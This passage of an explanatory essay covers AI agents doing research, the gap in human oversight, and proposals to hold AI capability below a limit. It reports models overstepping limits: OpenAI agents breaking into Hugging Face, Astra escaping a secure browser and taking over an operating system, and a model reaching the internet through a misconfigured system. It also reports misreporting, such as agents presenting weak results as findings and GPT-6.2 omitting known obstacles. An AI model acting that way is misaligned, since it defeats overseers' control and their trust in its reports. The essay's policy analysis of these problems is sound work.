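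### Two research papers without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 much vaguer goals. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

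The authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made poor research decisions. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the negative results as important findings. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget.

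The agents also used AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later criticised. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. This somewhat supports Leike's view that judging research is easier than doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

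The human review was unusually thorough. Experts who had spent months on the same questions read each paper, and Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' records. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are a small sample, although another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

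Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. The automated researchers did well when they had a score to improve and many attempts, and badly when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. That fits Carlsmith's expectation about which research would be easiest to automate, but alignment also requires judging what counts as a good answer.

The results are less encouraging about whether AI systems will become useful before they become dangerous. In the summer of 2026, leading models could not write a good conference paper on these questions, yet OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. That attack was far from a takeover, so it doesn't contradict Carlsmith's prediction, but models did gain some dangerous skills before they could do expert-level research.

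### Whether review has kept pace

The best measure for the plan would be Chan and colleagues' oversight gap, which is how far oversight falls short of what the research needs. OpenAI's account of its research intern leaves out the figures needed to estimate this gap, such as how much time researchers spend on review or how many defects they later find in AI-generated work.

OpenAI's figures suggest that there are 3.1 days of agent work to review for each human day. A researcher who followed only a tenth of that work in real time would spend almost a third of her working day on it. Agents may need less attention than that, but OpenAI does not say how much they get.

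Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This shows the need for review has grown faster than people's capacity for it. It doesn't prove the oversight gap has widened, because code that waits for a reviewer still gets reviewed. The gap widens when people respond to the queue by checking less carefully or letting code through unreviewed.

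AI reviewers can shorten the queue, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study. But when one copy of Opus 4.8 reviews another's work, both may miss the same mistake. A company could find out how often this happens by having people recheck a random sample of approved work. Reviewing every result as carefully as Kirgis and colleagues did would be too expensive, but people could review the sample that way.

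Outsiders have little evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't show this and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The evidence companies disclose can also be weak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

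There are clear signs of strain but no reliable measurement of the oversight gap. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety research will keep pace with capabilities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company published its account the same weekend its chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publicly track how far they have automated AI research. Such reports would reveal the gap only if they also covered how much of the work people had checked and what they had missed.

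## Proposals and decisions to hold capability below a limit

If people can't review AI research as fast as AI systems produce it, companies or governments could hold capability back until reviewers can keep up. They could forbid certain abilities, limit the computing power used in training, or build strong systems and restrict who may use them. Each approach requires someone to decide where to set the limit and what would justify raising it.

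The physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes a limit on the combination of three properties in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would limit training (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal in November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

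| Proposal | What it would limit | Where the limit lies | What would raise or lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Where the three properties meet, backed by hard limits on computing power | A guarantee that such systems are secure |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Systems that significantly outperform everyone on essentially all cognitive tasks | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
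| Scher and colleagues | Computation used to train a model, and some AI research | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | Possible conditions include years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project |
| OpenAI | How far superintelligence exceeds people | No number given | More confidence in safety, security and alignment, and growth in human abilities |

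### Leaving out one of three properties

Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that "human-level AI" is too vague a definition of AGI. He instead defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality and high intelligence.

A system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence still depends on people for something. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than anyone, but it can't do anything else. A self-driving car acts alone, but only on the road. A chatbot may be general and intelligent, but if it only answers questions, a person has to carry out its advice. A system with all three properties could recognise an obstacle in any field, work out a way around it and act without help, even if the obstacle was a person trying to switch it off.

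Aguirre would therefore allow what he calls Tool AI, including narrow tools that far exceed human ability. Stockfish, for example, is further beyond people at chess than any language model is at law, but people don't fear losing control to it. A developer wouldn't have to choose between performance and control for tasks that a narrow tool can do.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to limit, because users can add it later. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and feeding its answers back to it. A limit on autonomy would therefore have to cover what people do with a model as well as how the developer built it.

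Narrow tools can also be dangerous when people misuse them. A program that only finds flaws in software could help a criminal shut down a hospital. Aguirre's distinction is a better guide to which systems might escape human control than to which could do serious harm.

### From a prohibition to a number

The Statement on Superintelligence has over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement calls for a ban, whereas a 2023 open letter requested a temporary pause.

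A ban based on the Statement's definition of superintelligence would be hard to enforce. A regulator could compare a system with all humans on essentially all tasks only once the system existed, and by then its developer would already have broken the ban. Regulators need something they can measure before or during training.

Proposals usually set the limit on the amount of computation. Scher and colleagues count the floating-point operations in a training run, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Inspectors could estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they run, without knowing what the model will be able to do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium of this kind, modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

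Scher and colleagues propose a low limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as many, and anyone can download both models. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the limit. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also want to stop development before AI systems can automate AI research, which could happen well before superintelligence.

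To prevent secret training, the treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computers.

### How a fixed limit on computation erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount required falls threefold each year. If that continues, the computation needed after t years to match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations is

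computation needed = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

The result is sensitive to the rate. This table compares threefold progress with a slower and a faster rate, chosen for illustration:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Needed after five years | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years |
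| 5 times | 2 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 years |

After just over four years at the middle rate, a developer could match today's limit with a run small enough to need no approval. The rule about chips would also weaken. If 16 unmonitored chips each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about four years to complete 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual gains, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under eight weeks.

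The threefold rate is an average of past progress, so it is a weak guide to any particular year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of average progress in one step. Counting training operations also misses what a model gains by reasoning longer when people use it.

A government could lower the limit each year, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong. They would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient, although they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. If the restrictions worked, the limit would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests.

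Dangerous abilities have quickly become cheaper. In October 2026, less than eight weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra. According to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026), the company says that Terra also meets its highest threshold for cybersecurity ability and performs on par with Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Price doesn't show how much computation went into training, but a rule that covered only the most expensive models could have missed Terra.

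### OpenAI's limit relative to people

More efficient training methods would not weaken a limit on capability itself, because a developer using them would only reach the same limit sooner. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit the capability gap between AI and people, and to let that gap widen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

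OpenAI proposes to measure capability with several tests, mainly perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

The first problem arises partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are 10 and about 17.8, although they predicted the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. OpenAI has published figures on its own models' progress, but InfoCom notes that they come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

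Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people. A regulator would still have to decide at what score a system's overseers can no longer follow it. OpenAI partly avoids this problem at the first threshold by tying the limit to what overseers can do. Developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models, though OpenAI's own models have been getting harder to monitor. OpenAI leaves the most important number for society to decide, and InfoCom points out that it also doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

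### What OpenAI restricted and shelved in 2026

OpenAI had already restricted one of its models in September: Astra, which it judged to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. In tests, Astra broke out of a secure browser and took full control of a secure operating system.

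OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company limited access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers would get access first, followed by selected defenders. The public version would refuse requests for advanced cybersecurity work. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might catch some of the rest. Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cybersecurity versions for approved users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

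Restricting access makes misuse harder, but it does little if a thief copies the model or if the model misbehaves during development. OpenAI treats misbehaviour as a separate danger and relies on training, isolation and monitoring to address it.

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay lasted less than two months and ended with a stronger model than the one already on sale.

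It is unclear how much the delay improved the model's behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is similar to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with the original Astra, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1 was. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

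OpenAI also stopped certain large training runs for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one gained limited internet access through a misconfigured system, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This kind of review doesn't limit capability, because a model of any strength can pass if its safeguards are good enough.

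### A slower pace with no fixed ceiling

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants progress to slow but not stop at a particular level. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, and a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

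In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation. One proposal is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. People would have that time to study the model. If a generation normally takes d days and the wait adds w days, then

new pace ÷ old pace = d ÷ (d + w)

A 90-day wait would cut the pace of development by a third at a company that takes 180 days per generation, and by three-quarters at one whose AI systems had shortened the cycle to 30 days. The rule slows a company most when its development is fastest, and with a 90-day wait no company could complete more than about four generations a year. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

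Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training or release if a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities. Like OpenAI's reviews, this power would let capability rise without limit as long as safeguards kept up.

Anthropic is trying a weaker version of the waiting period, in which new models that advance the state of the art stay out of capabilities research for 14 days. If each generation takes 180 days, this lowers the pace by about 7%. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if security and alignment haven't improved enough. Smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

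### What people would give up

Holding AI back could lead to preventable deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A treaty that lasted for decades could delay many cures. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would mean giving up useful abilities.

Aguirre replies in *Keep the Future Human* that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI, and that companies would still have a huge market for smaller, more specialised systems. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow tool can advance science. But Alpöge used Claude, a general model, to find his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and nobody knows how many discoveries depend on combining knowledge from many fields.

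How someone weighs these drawbacks depends largely on how likely they think catastrophe is. A temporary limit would only delay most benefits, though they would come too late for some people, whereas humanity couldn't recover from extinction. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that developers can make the risk very small has much less reason to accept decades of delay.

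### Competitors who keep going

A company or country that pauses alone may simply be overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint pause by the United States and China might last only a couple of years before another country caught up, unless they enforced it worldwide.

The gaps between companies are smaller still. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

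A company that limits capability alone may lose ground to competitors. This is a strong objection to acting alone, but it is also the main argument for common rules. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If everyone had to meet the same standard, a cautious company would lose less by meeting it.

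Companies also affect how fast their rivals move. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the same strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks acceptable.

Rules could favour the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the critics' case that large laboratories can afford lawyers, help write the rules and then keep newcomers out, while nobody supervises the regulator. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the leading edge and would require clear procedures for blocking a model. This exemption would protect small companies only until they become serious competitors, which is when Le Pogam's objection matters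 most.

### Checking and enforcing a limit

Common rules help only if each party can check that the others are following them. Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections to locate existing chips, and giving inspectors physical access to them.

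Research is much harder to monitor, because a researcher can develop an idea without a large facility. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and protection for whistleblowers, and argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that nobody can predict how well this would work. If a country broke the agreement openly, the others could first impose sanctions and then disrupt its AI projects, though the disruption could lead to armed conflict.

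A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and international supervision to limit abuse.

The largest immediate obstacle is the Trump administration's refusal to slow AI development, because the treaty depends on American leadership and Amodei's principles depend on federal law. The administration has been more open to checks than to limits. Its accord with AI companies encourages steps similar to Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside laboratories, and, as Amodei notes, the administration has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

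Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, but Amodei's position is evidence against this. They report that he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, yet still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. More practically, Scher and colleagues suggest introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept before they agree to any limit.
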